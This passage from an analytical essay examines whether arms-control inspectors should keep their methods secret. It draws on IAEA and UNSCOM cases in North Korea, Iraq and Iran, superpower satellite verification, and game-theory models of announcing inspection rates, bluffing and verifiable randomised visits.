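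A host that has read the inspectors' files can make its story agree with everything they know, but it can't be sure the story will agree with what they learn later. The Institute for Science and International Security found that someone had altered the dates on official Iranian documents about Gchine, and that the new dates contradicted other Iranian records. The Institute could make that comparison only because Israel had seized Iran's nuclear archive.

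A random draw could have partly protected the 18 questions. If the inspectors had prepared 100 questions and picked 18 at random after arriving at Arak, Iran would have needed good answers to all 100, even if it had stolen the whole list. But the stolen list would still have shown Iran what the inspectors had noticed.

### Which secrets survived discovery

North Korea in 1992 and India in 1995 were caught by methods they at least partly knew about. North Korea let inspectors wipe its glove boxes, and India knew about satellites. Both misjudged how much the other side could learn, so the secret concerned the detection threshold more than the method. In both cases, the inspector or the watching state revealed this secret by using it, because it had to explain why it didn't believe the host.

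The techniques fared differently after that because some evidence is much easier to hide. A state can move equipment when no satellite is overhead, and the pictures from 1995 may have shown India which equipment to move. Swipe analysis did not depend much on surprise, because learning about it gave Iran no comparable way to remove every particle from a workshop. Inspectors were still using it to find undeclared uranium in 2024, more than three decades after North Korea learned what it could do.

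Prior knowledge was more fragile. The satellite photographs of North Korea's waste sites convinced the IAEA's governing board, but North Korea responded by keeping the inspectors out. An inspector who shows its evidence to the host at least knows that it has lost the element of surprise, but in Iran the inspectors could go on planning visits without knowing that Iran had read their plans. The case became public only because Israel had in turn stolen Iran's records.

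The record contains little about random selection by inspectors. The closest example is the IAEA's attempt to select fuel rods in North Korea. North Korea defeated it by refusing to let the inspectors choose, so it didn't need to learn which rods they wanted. Keeping a selection secret helps only if the host lets inspectors act on it.

We can't estimate from these cases how long a secret technique usually lasts, because a technique that is still catching violations in secret doesn't appear in any public history. The Office of Technology Assessment mentioned in 1995 that some detection technology then under development in the United States might have to be withheld from the IAEA for national security reasons. An average of the known cases would leave out the secrets that have lasted longest.

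Failures are also missing from the record. An inspector whose secret technique finds nothing has little reason to say so, and may not know whether the host was honest or had found a way around the check. After a nuclear explosion, everyone knows that the satellites missed the preparations, but a hidden workshop that inspectors never find leaves no such sign. Some hosts may also have given up a plan to cheat because they feared a technique they had read about or only suspected. That would count in the technique's favour, but it would go unrecorded too.

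Trials at known sites give a fairer picture because they show what a technique misses as well as what it catches. The IAEA's trials of environmental sampling in the 1990s confirmed most of the activities that the host countries had declared. Wipes picked up enriched uranium in an Australian building where a small centrifuge programme had closed 14 years earlier. They also revealed uranium depleted below the levels Australia had declared, which turned out to come from early centrifuge tests. Samples from the ocean off Japan were much less useful because the water had diluted the traces. The hosts were cooperating, however, so the results are weak evidence of how well the technique works against a host that has spent months cleaning.

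## What does secrecy cost an inspectorate in legitimacy?

A secret method can catch a host by surprise, but it also gives other states less reason to trust the inspectors. The host can't see what a device records or why inspectors chose a particular building, so it can call the inspection espionage, and even honest inspectors will find that hard to disprove. Other states may have to impose sanctions, or decide whether to go to war, based on evidence that they can't examine and that comes from a government with its own reasons for wanting them to act.

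### Eavesdropping for the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its weapons of mass destruction. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and left the nuclear programme to the IAEA. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA in 1991, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British investigation into the 2003 war, that inspectors could go anywhere, ask to see anyone and receive intelligence from governments, while no state could import Iraqi oil. Inspectors could also arrive without notice at sites Iraq had never declared.

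The Security Council expected the sanctions to make Iraq declare everything quickly. Instead, Iraq denied until 1995 that it had ever had a biological weapons programme, and Blix said that checking Iraq's statements turned into "hide and seek". Saddam Hussein had ordered the weapons destroyed in 1991, and Iraq had destroyed a very large part of them without inviting the inspectors, which violated the resolution. Iraq therefore couldn't prove that the weapons were gone, and UNSCOM kept looking for them.

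Iraq often seemed to know where a no-notice inspection was heading. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reports that UN officials suspected Iraqis assigned to the United Nations of passing on the inspectors' movements. Iraq used such warnings to hide evidence, in an operation the inspectors called the "concealment mechanism". According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Iraq changed this mechanism every 30 days, so inspectors had to act quickly on any tip. UNSCOM could not collect its own intelligence and depended on what governments gave it.

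In February 1996, UNSCOM began eavesdropping on the Iraqi security services that were hiding evidence from it. Inspectors at its Baghdad headquarters used equipment supplied by the United States, including commercial scanners, to follow conversations by radio, mobile phone and walkie-talkie. British and Israeli analysts helped interpret them. Because the same services protected Saddam Hussein, the inspectors also learned a great deal about his security. Scott Ritter, a former American marine who led the team, said that "we would dump it" if the information concerned Hussein's personal safety. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM at the time, insisted that the United Nations ran and controlled the operation.

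By Ritter's account, the United States took over the eavesdropping operation in April 1998, after pressing Britain and Israel to stop helping. By July the Americans had largely automated the system, and when Ritter resigned in August they had given UNSCOM no briefings on the results. They may have had a practical motive, since Time reports that the British were tired of digging through thousands of hours of recordings, 99% of them useless. Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, called it "completely false" that UNSCOM had handed over such an operation. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites a report that the Americans gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Even if that is right, the United States was deciding what the inspectors would learn from an operation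 that depended on their access.

The United States apparently also ran a second operation, which UNSCOM didn't know about. In 1996 technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to Baghdad. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a *Washington Post* investigation in which unnamed American officials said that the technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment. The antennas intercepted messages unrelated to prohibited weapons, sent by microwave between Iraqi commanders and their units. Ekeus, Butler and the UN secretary-general denied knowing about the operation. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence, but said that all of it was to support UNSCOM.

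Hosts fear this when they insist on taking an inspector's equipment apart, and the same fear is behind allegations of backdoors in AI chips. If the newspaper was right, UNSCOM's leaders didn't know what their own equipment contained, so they could have assured Iraq, in good faith but wrongly, that it carried only pictures.

### What the eavesdropping gained and what its exposure cost

The first reports appeared on 6 January 1999, three weeks after the inspectors had left Iraq, so the exposure did not end the inspections. Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring at the end of October. The inspectors withdrew on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. The strikes hit several organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating, including the headquarters of Iraqi intelligence. Lynch found it unclear whether the Americans had used the intercepts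 to choose targets, but the list of targets made it plausible that they had.

The exposure made it very hard for UNSCOM to return to Iraq. The news agency IPS judged in 1999 that the United States and Britain could no longer push for a return to the old arrangement. Butler, already under attack in the Security Council, announced in February that he would not seek another term. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and inspections did not resume until 27 November 2002. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that the scandal had discredited the whole of UNSCOM and was one reason for replacing it.

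Iraq might have expelled the inspectors, and the Security Council might have wanted a new body, even if nobody had hidden an antenna. Ekeus told UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, that Iraq had lost interest in cooperating in 1997, when the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that sanctions would stay. Russia, France and China wanted to lift the sanctions and rely on monitoring instead. But Iraq had complained of spying for years, and UNSCOM's supporters could no longer dismiss the complaint as an excuse.

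By then, UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles of prohibited range and disposed of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, filled and unfilled, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999). It is difficult to attribute much of this to the eavesdropping. UNSCOM had uncovered the biological programme by 1995, the year before the eavesdropping began, helped by the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. Most of the weapons the inspectors were still looking for no longer existed. Blix said in the Arms Control Association's *Interview with Hans Blix* that UNSCOM "hardly ever stumbled upon something". Ekeus maintained that the system helped inspectors counter Iraq's concealment, and it may well have done, but Lynch's report gives no example of a weapon found this way.

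UNSCOM's defenders reply that Iraq left it few alternatives. Announced visits would have found little, and Iraq could often anticipate the unannounced ones. Duelfer told the Washington File (2002), an American government news service, that the security services close to Saddam Hussein appeared to run the concealment. If so, inspectors couldn't eavesdrop on the people hiding weapons without also eavesdropping on the people guarding the president. American officials argued that this overlap was Iraq's own fault.

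This is a reasonable defence of the operation that UNSCOM ran itself, with a rule for discarding information outside its mandate. It doesn't cover the hidden antennas, which did nothing for disarmament. A speaker at the Washington Institute, whose talk Moghadam summarised, made a similar distinction, saying that Iraqi obstruction had forced UNSCOM into "an extraordinary effort" but that the United States had "perverted the UNSCOM process".

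The secrecy may even have encouraged Iraq to hide things. UNMOVIC's list of possible motives for the concealment, reproduced in Kerr (2006), includes concern that other states would use the inspections to collect intelligence, though UNMOVIC couldn't tell which motive mattered most. The suspicion was old. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the United Nations refused to reveal anything about the inspectors' backgrounds, and that this policy fuelled Iraqi conspiracy theories.

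### Intelligence that flows one way

The Security Council's panel, which reported in March 1999, wanted inspectors to keep their plans confidential and protect the sources of their tips, partly because governments share more with an organisation that can keep a secret. It also wanted intelligence to flow only one way, from governments to inspectors. It recommended that the inspectorate employ its own staff wherever possible instead of borrowing them from governments, set specifications for all its monitoring equipment, down to the power units, and buy new technology independently.

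Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, adopted the one-way rule. UNSCOM's teams had flown in through an American base in Bahrain, where they received briefings before inspections and gave reports afterwards. UNMOVIC moved its transit point to Cyprus. Blix admitted that the rule was not completely rigid and that inspectors probably did tell governments whether their tips had proved correct. Some leakage is unavoidable, because a government that supplies a tip can learn something by watching where the inspectors go next.

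The new arrangement was tested in March 2003, as the United States prepared for war. UN News' *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain* (2003) reports Blix telling the Security Council that inspectors had so far found no evidence of the mobile biological weapons plants or underground facilities that intelligence agencies had described. Most council members couldn't examine the intelligence themselves, but they could hear from inspectors who had gone to look and didn't work for the governments making the claims. The inspectors' report didn't prevent the war, but it proved much more accurate than the intelligence.

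### Safeguards that depend on all available information

The IAEA also changed its methods after discovering how much Iraq had hidden from it. Blix recalled an old complaint that the agency spent more time on Canada than on Libya. The agency used to answer that a police force can concentrate on a crime-ridden district, but international inspectors are more like airport security staff, who examine every passenger the same way. After 1991 it moved some way towards the police model. Under what it now calls the state-level concept, the IAEA looks at a country as a whole and tailors its inspections to it, using all the information it has. Most of the outside information is public, but some comes from other governments' intelligence services.

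Russian diplomats called this approach "intelligence-driven". *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) traces their objections to several disputes over Iran. Russia was surprised in 2009 when American intelligence revealed a secret enrichment plant at Fordo. It also disliked how the IAEA handled information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. In 2011 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, relied partly on intelligence from member states when he suggested that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. Russia feared that bad information could give the United States and its allies a pretext for interfering in countries where Russia had allies and interests. In 2012 it argued that member states should formally approve the concept. Iran's ambassador accused Western countries of using it to enter the "national security domain" of developing countries.

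In September 2012 the member states asked Amano to explain the concept to the IAEA's board. A few weeks later, someone gave the Associated Press (AP) an Iranian document with calculations of the power of a nuclear explosion. The AP said the leak came from officials of a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme, who wanted to strengthen the case for stopping it. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably already seen and evaluated the document. A government that supplies secret evidence to inspectors can publish it whenever that suits its policy, and the inspectors then look like part of its campaign.

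According to Hibbs, the inspectors themselves also have trouble checking such evidence. If they doubt a public database, they can talk to the people who run it. But a government will usually degrade a satellite photograph before handing it over, which makes it harder to authenticate. The IAEA then cannot show the evidence to the accused state or be entirely sure of it.

Amano said in December 2012 that there was "basic support" for the changes, though member states were asking "how far we should go". The secretariat answered more fully in reports to the board in August 2013 and August 2014, saying that the concept created no new rights or obligations, that it would apply to every state, and that any differences in treatment would depend on objective factors, such as a country's nuclear industry and its cooperation with the agency. It did not agree to stop using information from governments.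 Member states welcomed these assurances, and the IAEA has since drawn up individual approaches for well over a hundred countries.

The list of factors is public but the approaches are not, so a state can find out what kinds of evidence count but not how much weight the IAEA gave to a particular tip. If inspectors instead choose a declared plant by random draw, they can prove afterwards that the draw was fair, and nobody needs to ask which government was behind the visit. But the IAEA wanted the extra information to find undeclared sites, which aren't in the draw.

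### Iran and the evidence from Israel

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported its conclusions about undeclared nuclear activities at four places in Iran. In a reply that the IAEA circulated three days later, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran claimed that the main assessments were "entirely derived" from documents and claims supplied by Israel, which it described as an enemy that had attacked and sabotaged Iranian sites and assassinated nuclear scientists. Iran also complained that the IAEA had raised some accusations, including one about a disc of uranium metal, for the first time and without showing it any supporting document. The IAEA had also relied on what Iran called a single poor-quality satellite image to trace containers from one site to another.

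Some of these complaints are fair if Iran described the evidence accurately. A state can't properly answer a document that it hasn't seen, and Israel was hardly a neutral source. But the case against Iran also rested on man-made uranium particles that inspectors had found at three undeclared places. In its reply, Iran doesn't dispute this finding, but suggests that saboteurs put the particles there and offers to supply supporting documents "in due course". Even if inspectors used Israel's files to decide where to look, the particles were still evidence whether or not the files were genuine. An inspector can often use a secret tip to decide where to go, and then make accusations only about what the visit reveals.

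The board's decision also avoided some of the difficulty, because members could judge whether Iran had answered the inspectors' questions without deciding whether every Israeli document was authentic. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the board found on 12 June 2025 that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance. The IAEA says it can't give an assurance that Iran's programme is exclusively peaceful until Iran helps to resolve the outstanding issues.

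Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In Cairo that September, Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for new inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

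By late 2026 the IAEA's only inspections in Iran were at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency still couldn't verify a stockpile last estimated at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which inspectors should normally check every month. It also didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November. Iran's ambassador replied that this amounted to blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by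 the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

The bombing did far more than secret evidence to cause this breakdown, but fear of espionage now makes it harder to repair. In a letter to the IAEA, Iran objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. It demanded that nobody disclose, misuse or exploit what the inspectors learned. The IAEA has accused Iran of obtaining the agency's own confidential documents, which weakens Iran's complaint. Still, Iran takes a risk if it tells the inspectors where its enriched uranium is so that they can measure it, because an air force that obtained their report could bomb the uranium.

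### Why the superpowers accepted each other's satellites

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted secret methods in their arms treaties, which from 1972 onwards relied on "national technical means of verification". SIPRI's *Technology and politics* points out that no treaty defined the phrase, even though the negotiators defined far more trivial terms in detail. The Americans had sensitive systems that they didn't want to discuss, and worried that an incomplete list would leave everything else unprotected. The Soviet Union probably had methods of its own to hide, and American negotiators said it also didn't want to recognise American listening posts in third countries.

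The two sides agreed on how to treat each other's methods without describing their own. Each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, and not to use deliberate concealment that would impede verification. They could still interfere with intelligence gathering unrelated to the treaties, so they had plenty of room to argue about where the boundary lay.

The Soviet Union at first regarded satellite photography, like spy plane flights, as a violation of international law. It dropped the objection in 1963 without explaining why. According to SIPRI, the most likely explanation is that Soviet leaders realised satellites were as useful to them as to the Americans. From 1961 until President Carter admitted it in 1978, American officials did not publicly acknowledge photographing Soviet territory from space. Their silence probably helped the Soviet advocates of satellites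 win their internal argument.

The bargain worked less well for telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. These can reveal how heavy a load the missile carries, which the SALT II treaty limited, but they also help an enemy estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. An understanding attached to the treaty allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry unless this impeded verification. The Soviet Union had begun encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how capable American monitoring satellites were. In 1984 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating the understanding, although the United States had never ratified the treaty. SIPRI suggests that states accepted satellite photography partly because it was so hard to block. Hiding a missile base from a camera takes elaborate camouflage,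 whereas encrypting a radio signal is simple.

A host would find a secret device inside a facility much harder to accept than a satellite. A satellite photographs only what is visible from above, so the host can keep its unrelated secrets under a roof. The host can't limit what an unknown device under that roof records, except by taking it apart or removing it. Both superpowers had satellites, so each gave up roughly what it gained, while Iraq had no comparable access to American bases. By the time of the treaties, both superpowers also knew that the satellites were there to spy, whereas Iraq had reason to think that UNSCOM's relay equipment was there to carry pictures from cameras.

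Even the superpowers' arrangement did little for anyone else who wanted to check an accusation. SIPRI thought official secrecy about satellites had outlived its usefulness, and that Carter might otherwise have released photographs to support the ratification of SALT II. States without satellites often wanted an international system instead. In a treaty between two superpowers, each government mainly had to convince itself, but the IAEA has to persuade a board of 35 countries. Commercial satellites have made this easier. In February 2026, the agency relied on commercial images when it asked Iran about vehicles near a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Other governments can buy those images and examine them for themselves.

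## Is an inspector better off announcing or hiding its plan?

An inspector can announce how often it will visit without saying when. A host that can then work out its chance of getting caught may decide not to cheat, and in the standard models of inspection the announcement leaves the inspector better off. It is harder to say whether the inspector should also disclose how well its methods work, because that depends on what the host already believes and whether it could use the information to hide its cheating better.

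### A game between a host and an inspector

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) reports that game theorists began studying inspections in the 1960s because of arms control. In a small invented example, the host decides each month whether to cheat and the inspector decides whether to visit, and neither knows the other's choice. Cheating takes the whole month, and we assume for now that any visit during that month will reveal it. In each cell, the first number is the host's payoff and the second is the inspector's.

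| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Host complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Host cheats | −4, −5 | +1, −10 |

The inspector loses 1 by visiting an honest host, because visits cost money and reduce goodwill. It loses 5 even when it catches the host cheating, because the inspections were supposed to prevent it. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) describes it as a standard assumption that both sides prefer compliance to a violation that the inspector catches.

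No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the host complies, so the visits are wasted. The inspector then stops visiting, and the host starts to cheat. The only stable outcome, called an equilibrium, is for both sides to choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

If the inspector visits with probability p, a host that cheats can expect

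−4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 5p

A host that complies gets 0, so it is indifferent when p = 0.2. If the host cheats with probability q, the inspector expects −(1 − q) − 5q = −1 − 4q from a visit and −10q from staying away. These are equal when q = 1/6. In equilibrium, the inspector visits one month in five, the host cheats one month in six, and the inspector's average payoff is −10/6, about −1.67.

Harsher penalties don't reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the inspector can visit half as often, but the host still cheats one month in six, because q depends only on the inspector's payoffs. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, credit the political scientist George Tsebelis with the same point about criminal law, that heavier punishment changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it.

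### Announcing the rate

Now suppose the inspector announces that it will visit with probability 0.25, and the host believes it. Cheating would give the host an expected payoff of 1 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.25, so it complies. The inspector then loses only an average of 0.25 a month, from visiting an honest host. By visiting slightly more often and saying so, the inspector raises its payoff from −1.67 to −0.25. The host gets 0 either way.

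Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, based it on the fact that the inspector is free to announce its strategy, while the host has promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break its word. Von Stengel proves that the best rate to announce is the equilibrium rate, here 0.2, or slightly above it so that the host isn't indifferent. So the improvement comes almost entirely from the host's response and not from extra visits.

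The inspector makes only the rate public. The draw of months is its key and stays secret.

The inspector can also announce its alarm threshold. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) report in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that various international safeguards systems notify the host of their procedures. In their model, the inspector first announces which measurements will set off an alarm. The host then decides whether to steal material and how to spread the theft over time. As with the IAEA's sample sizes, the inspector plans for the host's best reply, for a given rate of false alarms. False alarms weaken deterrence because a host that expects to suffer from them even if it is honest has less to gain from honesty.

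Security forces use similar methods. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues mention two programs based on games in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker responds. Los Angeles airport has used one since 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshals use the other.

The inspector has to know roughly how much the host values cheating. If undetected cheating is worth 4 to the host instead of 1, the inspector must visit more than half the time to deter it. If the inspector announced a rate of 0.25, this host would know it could expect to gain 2 by cheating. An inspector that can't make enough visits to deter such a host may prefer to keep its rate secret.

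### When the host misjudges the check

Real visits can miss cheating. If a visit finds it with probability d, the host's expected payoff from cheating becomes 1 − 5pd, where p is the visit rate, so the host complies only if pd, its overall chance of getting caught, is above 0.2. At a visit rate of 0.25, d must be above 0.8. If d is 0.5, the inspector must visit more than 40% of the time, and if d is below 0.2, even visiting every month can't deter this host.

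But the host acts on its belief about d, which may be wrong. Suppose the inspector keeps to a public rate of 0.25. The table gives the inspector's payoff in brackets.

| True value of d | Host's belief | Inspector says nothing about d | Inspector discloses the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Host cheats (−8.75) | Host complies (−0.25) |
| 0.5 | 1 | Host complies (−0.25) | Host cheats (−9.38) |
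| 1, but 0.5 after disclosure | 1 | Host complies (−0.25) | Host cheats (−9.38) |

In the first row, the inspector has a better method than the host realises. The host expects to gain 0.375 by cheating, so it cheats, and the inspector catches it a quarter of the time. Both sides would have been better off if the host had known about the method, though people may remember these catches as a triumph for secrecy.

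The second row is a bluff. The host complies because it overestimates a mediocre method, so disclosure would end its compliance. But the inspector could tell the truth and visit more often. At a rate of 0.45, the host would comply even knowing that d is 0.5, and the inspector's payoff would be −0.45. Bluffing improves that payoff by only 0.2, and if the host discovers the truth without the inspector noticing, the payoff falls to −9.38. On these figures, bluffing is better only if the chance of this is below about 2%. An inspector that can't make the extra visits has more reason to bluff, since a host that knew the truth would have reason to cheat.

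In the third row, the method works only while the host doesn't understand it. The satellite pictures India saw in 1995 may be an example. If disclosure cut d only from 1 to 0.9, the host would still comply at a visit rate of 0.25.

A check meets Kerckhoffs's principle when disclosure leaves d unchanged. The third row then can't occur, and an inspector with a good check can only gain by making sure the host knows how good it is. Random sampling of declared containers comes close to meeting the principle. But a check can meet the principle and still be too weak to deter anyone, in which case disclosure reveals that weakness to the host.

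An inspector might try to disclose how well a method performs without explaining how it works. The host must then either trust the claim or see a demonstration, which may reveal part of the method.

### What silence tells the host

A host that isn't told d will estimate it. Suppose it thinks an inspector is equally likely to have a good method (d = 1) or a mediocre one (d = 0.5). If both kinds of inspector stay silent, the host will assume the average, 0.75. At a visit rate of 0.25, that gives a 19% chance of getting caught, which is just too low to deter the host. An inspector with a good method therefore has a reason to prove it. Once inspectors with good methods do so, the host knows that a silent inspector has a mediocre one.

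This reasoning fails if the host thinks that more than 60% of inspectors have good methods, because the average is then above 0.8 and silence is enough to deter it. Good inspectors then have little to gain by speaking up, and mediocre ones can hide among them. It also fails if disclosure would ruin the good method, because a good inspector then has its own reason to stay silent and the host can't take silence as a sign of weakness.

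Economists and engineers have studied the same problem for governments that protect targets against terrorists. Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, ask whether a defender should disclose the truth about its defences, lie about them or say nothing. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, report that a defender does at least as well by telling the truth if the attacker already knows what kind of defender it faces and telling the truth costs no more than hiding it. A defender with private information, for example about how effective its patrols are, may do better by hiding the truth or lying.

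In one of their examples, silence is a sign of strength. A defender protects a target over two periods, and the attacker thinks there is a 90% chance that its patrols are weak. The defender loses nothing by telling the truth, 1 unit by staying silent and 2 by lying. If the attacker loses little by attacking, it will attack whatever the defender says, and if it loses a great deal, it will never attack, so hiding is useless in both cases. If the loss is in between, the attacker would attack a weak defender but not a strong one. The strong defender then stays silent in the first period while the weak one tells the truth. This lets the attacker tell them apart, and it doesn't attack the strong one in the second period.

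When Zhuang and colleagues made the attack somewhat more expensive, the weak defender copied the strong one's silence a third of the time, and the attacker attacked silent defenders with probability 17/20. Silence is a poor signal of strength once weak defenders imitate it, and a weak inspectorate can easily stay silent.

### Making the announcement believable

An inspector that announces its plan is also tempted to abandon it. Once the host believes the announcement and complies, every visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and finds nothing. The inspector would do better by skipping visits, but a host that expects this will cheat. Von Stengel accordingly notes that the inspector must be able to commit itself to the plan.

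The host can check the announced rate by counting visits, but this is slow. If the monthly rate is 0.25, ten months without a visit would happen by chance only about 6% of the time, so the host would soon suspect an inspector that had stopped altogether. But it would need about 300 months of records to distinguish a rate of 0.25 from one of 0.2 with reasonable confidence. An inspector could cut its visits enough that they no longer deter, and neither side's records would show it for decades.

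Maschler's solution, as von Stengel describes it, was a "roulette wheel" or similar device that calls for a visit with a probability the host can verify. The difficulty is that the host must be able to check the wheel without seeing where it stops. A standard cryptographic technique makes this possible:

1. The inspector picks a random number from 0 to 3 and sends the host an encrypted commitment to it, which the inspector can't change later and the host can't read.
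2. The host sends back its own number from 0 to 3.
3. The inspector adds the two numbers and visits that month if the sum is 0 or 4.
4. At the end of the month, the inspector reveals its number, and the host checks that it matches the commitment and that the inspector followed the result.

The inspector has to choose its number before it sees the host's, so it can't pick one that avoids a visit. The host doesn't know the inspector's number, so it can't predict the result. If either side picks at random, the chance of a visit is exactly one in four.

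A treaty might instead promise a fixed number of visits, which is easy to verify but deters less. Suppose the inspector makes exactly one visit in four months, and the host wants to cheat once. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should visit with probability 1/8 in each of the first three months and 5/8 in the last. The host complies until the visit and can then cheat safely if any months are left, which has a 3/8 chance of happening.

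If the inspector decides at random each month, with a 1/4 chance of visiting, it makes the same number of visits on average, but the host never knows that a month is safe. With the payoffs in the example, the host never cheats. However, the inspector's workload is less predictable. It makes no visits in about 32% of four-month periods, and three or four visits in about 5%. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of visits instead of a number, and use a public randomisation device.

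Von Stengel also proves that the best schedule for a fixed number of visits doesn't depend on how many violations the host plans or has already committed undetected. This is useful because the inspector can't know how many violations it has missed. The result holds only if the penalty is proportional to what the host would gain from each violation.

If the inspector can't convince the host that its visits will be random, predictable visits may be better. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, studies a principal who gives an agent instructions and pays for inspections. A principal with full commitment power inspects some agents at random, but one with limited commitment does best by inspecting either with certainty or not at all. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that predictable, periodic inspections are best in a continuing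 relationship, with a pause whenever the agent reports its own non-compliance.

In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, non-compliance tends to persist, so it is likely to still be there when the inspector arrives. That assumption would fit an undeclared reactor, but not equipment that the host can load onto a lorry the day before a scheduled visit.

### What hosts learn over repeated rounds

A host can expose a bluff by testing it. If the host is cheating when the inspectors come and they leave without noticing, it knows immediately that d is less than 1. But a host deterred by the bluff never runs this test, so the bluff can last for years.

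A bluff is less likely to last when there are many hosts. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model a large population of hosts who watch one another and copy whoever seems to be doing better, rather than a single calculating host. One host that cheats and gets away with it may then be enough to show the others that the inspector was bluffing. An inspector whose method is better than hosts believe also benefits when hosts watch one another, because they see cheaters getting caught, but only after some hosts have cheated.

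How long a secret lasts depends on how much the other side sees. In one version of a model by Zhuang and colleagues, the attacker learns at the start of each period what the defender did in the previous one. Secrecy or deception then works for one period at most, because the attacker compares the defender's message with its actual defences. In another version, the attacker learns neither the past defences nor the results of past attacks, and for some costs of attack the defender lies successfully in both periods. Inspectors' situation is usually closer to the first version, because they have to explain their findings to the host, as the IAEA did in North Korea.

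*Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013) calculates how long a player with private information keeps its advantage when a series of rivals can partly see how intensively it is acting. An inspector with a secret method is in a similar position, because it has to use the method to catch anyone with it, and using the method can reveal it.

Sayin and Başar (2019), in *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, accept that advanced attackers will eventually learn any defence that is widely used. They therefore want the defender to commit to a policy that accounts for how an attacker who knows it would respond. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, though their subject is deception.

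### Where secrecy beats commitment

The strongest result in favour of secrecy comes from a model of police patrols. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues (2017) imagine a police station that protects three districts, A, B and C. If a district is attacked while undefended, the police lose 12 for A or B and 2 for C, and the attacker gains the same amount. On any day, the station is equally likely to have one patrol or two, and a patrol stops any attack in its district.

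If the police reveal how many patrols they have, a station with one patrol divides its time equally between A and B and loses 6 on average. A station with two patrols covers A and B seven-eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time. An attack on any district then causes an average loss of 1.5.

Now suppose that a station with two patrols puts one in plain clothes. The attacker always sees one patrol and can't tell whether there is another, so it attacks A or B, as it would if there were only one. A station with two patrols has one in each of those districts and loses nothing, while a station with one patrol still loses 6. Averaged over one-patrol and two-patrol days, secrecy reduces the loss from 3.75 to 3.

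Guo and colleagues prove that when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, the defender always does at least as well with this kind of secrecy as without it. A small change in the payoffs can reverse this. If the police gain 8 by stopping an attack in C, a station with two patrols does better to reveal both, because the attacker then chooses C and the police gain 0.5 on average instead of 0. In simulated games with 20 targets, secrecy was better on average only when interests were almost completely opposed, above about 0.93 on a scale where 1 means completely opposed.

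These results assume that the attacker knows how likely the police are to have one patrol or two, but can't watch them long enough to discover their strategy. Guo and colleagues consider such surveillance unrealistic for hidden patrols, but a host that receives inspectors year after year has much better opportunities to observe them. The model also allows the police to hide a patrol but not to pretend to have one that doesn't exist, so the results don't support bluffing.

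The most important difference from an inspection is that the attacker always attacks somewhere. The police can't deter it, so they try to lure it into a district they have covered. A host can choose to comply, and both sides prefer compliance to a violation that the inspector catches. Their interests are therefore far from opposed, and an inspector that hides its strength may provoke the cheating it wanted to prevent.

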